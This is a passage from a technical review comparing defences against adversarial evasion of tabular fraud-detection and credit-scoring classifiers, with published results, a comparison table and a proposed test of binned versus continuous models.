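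After interviewing fraud experts, the researchers gave each change an attacker can make a penalty from 0 to 100 points. Disguising a location adds 4 points, changing the amount adds up to 26, and switching to a completely different card adds 49. In each round of training, a search alters 5% of the fraudulent payments to lower their fraud scores, and LightGBM then adds trees to correct its mistakes.

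The test used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Performance was measured by partial AUC, which here amounts to the average recall over all thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest payments. On unaltered payments, the undefended classifier scored 0.42, and adversarial training lowered this by 4% to 7%, to roughly 0.39 or 0.40. But adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended classifier did no better than guessing.

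If the trained classifier lost nothing more under a moderate attack, it would be the better choice once between 13% and 23% of frauds were altered in this way. It probably did lose something, so this estimate is optimistic. The loss on clean data may also be easy to underestimate. The selected configuration lost only about 1% on validation data, but at least 4% on the later payments in the test set.

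This classifier is continuous in name only, because LightGBM bins its inputs by default. The method applies equally to a scorecard with ten bins per feature. If one delay can cross several bin edges at once, a defender who measures the distance to each edge separately will overestimate how hard evasion is.

### Recent results on financial models

Newer studies of adversarial training disagree about how much it helps. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) trained a small neural network on credit-default data and attacked it by changing each standardised feature by up to 0.05. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Adversarial training raised it from 0.735 to 0.743 on unaltered records and from about 0.658 to 0.666 under attack.

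The attack lowered performance by 0.077 both before and after training, so the trained network was slightly better in general but no less sensitive to the attack. The paper describes this improvement as recovering much of the lost performance. The network's probabilities also became more reliable under attack, with the average calibration error falling from about 8% to 3%, which would matter to a lender that uses them to set interest rates. This is a single small study by an independent researcher, so it is weak evidence either way.

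In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model against one attack also protects it against others. They used Lending Club loans and changed only the fields an applicant controls. Training against one gradient-based attack helped against others of the same family but did little against large random changes. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered records.

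That is a reason to be cautious about studies that train and test with the same kind of attack, including the adversarial-training results of Zeng and colleagues. It also matters when adding adversarial training to a binned classifier, because gradient-based training may include few jumps across bin edges.

Tabular foundation models, a newer option, are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. They classify a record using up to several thousand labelled records supplied as context, without training on the bank's data. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. On Lending Club data, the attacks cut TabPFNv2's recall from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%. XGBoost's recall fell to a similar level, from 67.9% to 10.3%.

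One defence for TabPFNv2 replaces some of the records in the model's context with attacked versions and leaves its weights unchanged. This raised recall under attack to 41.2%, compared with 12.0% for ordinary adversarial training of the weights. Replacing the records lowered overall accuracy on unaltered records from 68.1% to 67.5%.

Some conventional neural networks did much better after adversarial training. TabTransformer's recall under attack was 69.9%. But the training reduced two other networks' recall on unaltered records, from 66.0% to 16.7% for STG and to zero for TabNet. Recall also doesn't account for false positives, so a classifier that flagged everyone would score 100%. TabTransformer's result is promising, but a lender would need to know how many good customers it turned away.

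### The published figures side by side

Each pair of figures lists the undefended classifier first and the defended one second. The two rows marked "earlier" come from the later work by Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues on merging values.

| Defence | Data | Metric | Attack and budget | Unaltered records | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove changeable features | Twitter bots | Accuracy | Any change to those features | 77.5% → 77.3% | 77.3% after removal |
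| Remove changeable features | IEEE-CIS | Accuracy | Any change to those features | 75.5% → 68.5% | 68.5% after removal |
| Remove changeable features | HomeCredit | Accuracy | Any change to those features | 68.0% → 55.6% | 55.6% after removal |
| Adversarial training, TabNet (earlier) | IEEE-CIS | Accuracy | Graph search, $10 | 79.0% → 74.9% | 40.1% → 72.6% |
| Merged values, LightGBM (earlier) | IEEE-CIS | Accuracy | Graph search, $10 | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
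| Robust trees | Twitter spam | Accuracy and mean evasion cost | Exact solver, no limit | 99.38% → 96.54% | Cost 0.010 → 0.106 |
| Training with changes carried through | Card payments | Partial AUC | Greedy search, moderate budget | 4% to 7% lower | Avoids a loss of about 30% |
| Adversarial training, small network | Credit default | AUROC | Ten gradient steps, 0.05 per feature | 0.735 → 0.743 | 0.658 → 0.666 |
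| Attacked context, TabPFNv2 | Lending Club | Recall | Gradient and genetic search, distance 0.5 | 59.7% → 60.4% | 9.0% → 41.2% |
| Adversarial training, TabTransformer | Lending Club | Recall | Gradient and genetic search, distance 0.5 | 70.2% → 74.5% | 5.6% → 69.9% |

Only the two "earlier" rows and the two Lending Club rows allow a direct comparison between defences, because the rows in each pair share the same data, prices, budget and attack. The other figures can be compared only within their own row. In the Twitter rows, for example, one classifier detects automated accounts and the other detects harmful links.

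Comparing merging with removal in the IEEE-CIS rows would be unfair to removal. Merging kept 78.5% accuracy under attack and removal kept only 68.5%, but the merging figure is for an attacker with a $10 budget, while the removal figure holds for any budget. Removal also discarded the card type, which the $10 attacker could not have changed because changing it costs $20. A fairer test would remove only the device type and email domain.

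None of the rows isolates the effect of binning a numerical feature, because none of the studies compares binned and continuous versions of the same classifier.

### A head-to-head test

No published test appears to compare binned and continuous versions of one fraud classifier under the same attack. Studies of attacks on tabular data often don't test defences at all. Of those that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 tested their attack against no defence, 15 against one, and only 4 against several.

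A cleaner way to measure how the jumps between bins affect accuracy is to compare two logistic regressions with the same bin edges, one using one-hot bins and the other using Liu and colleagues' straight lines between edges. Both can follow a curve with almost the same number of weights, but only the one-hot version has jumps. A logistic regression on raw values is a worse comparison because it can't follow a curve, so its accuracy would differ from the binned version's for reasons unrelated to the jumps.

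The attack can be exact for both one-hot bins and straight lines between edges. With one-hot bins, it tries the cheapest value in every reachable bin. With straight lines and a fixed cost per unit of change, at least one cheapest evasion has every feature, except possibly one, either unchanged or exactly on an edge. If two changed features were between edges, the attacker could move one further and the other less without changing the score, and trading in one direction would never raise the cost. The search can therefore try only the unchanged value and the edges for all features but one, then calculate the last value directly.

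HomeCredit is the best public candidate for this comparison. The features an attacker can change matter a great deal to the classifier, and they include external credit scores and income, which costs the attacker $1 for each $1 increase. IEEE-CIS is unsuitable as long as the attacker can change only categorical features. The Twitter bot data has numerical features with published prices, but removing them barely affects performance, so a difference between two ways of coding them would be of little practical use. Because HomeCredit covers credit risk rather than fraud, a bank would do better to use its own fraud records and prices.

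The rest of the test could follow the earlier checklist, with these settings:

1. Train both versions with 5, 20 and 100 bins per feature, repeat each with several random splits of the data, and set every threshold to flag 1% of honest customers.
2. Attack the same fraud records in every version, and carry each change through to aggregate features.
3. Report PR-AUC on unaltered records and the share of all fraud that each version still catches when the attacker can spend $10, $100 or $1,000.
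4. Repeat the test with adversarial training for both versions, and include a classifier without the changeable features.

Testing the binned and continuous versions on the same records, rather than on separate samples, can cut the sampling error of the difference in evasion rates by about a third. Suppose that, of 2,000 frauds, 160 evade only the binned version and 100 evade only the continuous one. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the versions were tested on separate samples of 2,000 frauds, and 20% evaded the binned version and 17% the continuous one, the standard error would be about 1.2 points.

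The staircase calculation predicts that one-hot bins will do worse when the attacker can change many features and the number of bins is moderate. If the attacker can change only one feature, the average effort needed to evade each version should be similar. If the binned version does better with ten changeable features and 20 bins, the calculation omits something important, perhaps that most fraud records are far from any bin edge that would help the attacker.

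Some of the software for this comparison already exists. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool for attacking tabular classifiers, and demonstrates it on a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. AURORA adjusts its distance measure for the quality of the altered records, but a fraud team would still have to work out how much each change would cost an attacker.

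### Which option suits which classifier

Removal is worth trying first because it takes minutes and needs no estimate of the attacker's budget. If PR-AUC hardly falls, the defender can stop there. If it falls a lot, removing only the features that cost a few cents to change may be a reasonable compromise, though the attacker will then change the next cheapest ones.

For a team that already uses boosted trees on numerical features, robust splitting requires the least change to the system. It makes sense to start with a small reach and increase it only while the measured difficulty of evasion keeps rising. If many of the features are totals and counts over time, Feedzai's method is a better fit, but the team must build and maintain models that estimate how those features change.

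Cost-aware adversarial training suits a team that can run a neural network and has reasonable estimates of what it costs an attacker to change each feature, especially if many of the features an attacker can change are categorical. The profit-based version fits best when a few large payments account for most of the losses.

A lender that has to explain every decision may be unable to use any of these models, but it can still replace one-hot bins with straight lines between the same edges. This removes the jumps at the edges and leaves a scorecard that an analyst can read. Tabular foundation models are harder to recommend for fraud at present because the ones tested could use only 10,000 records as context. At a fraud rate of 1%, those records would include about 100 frauds unless the bank selected more of them.
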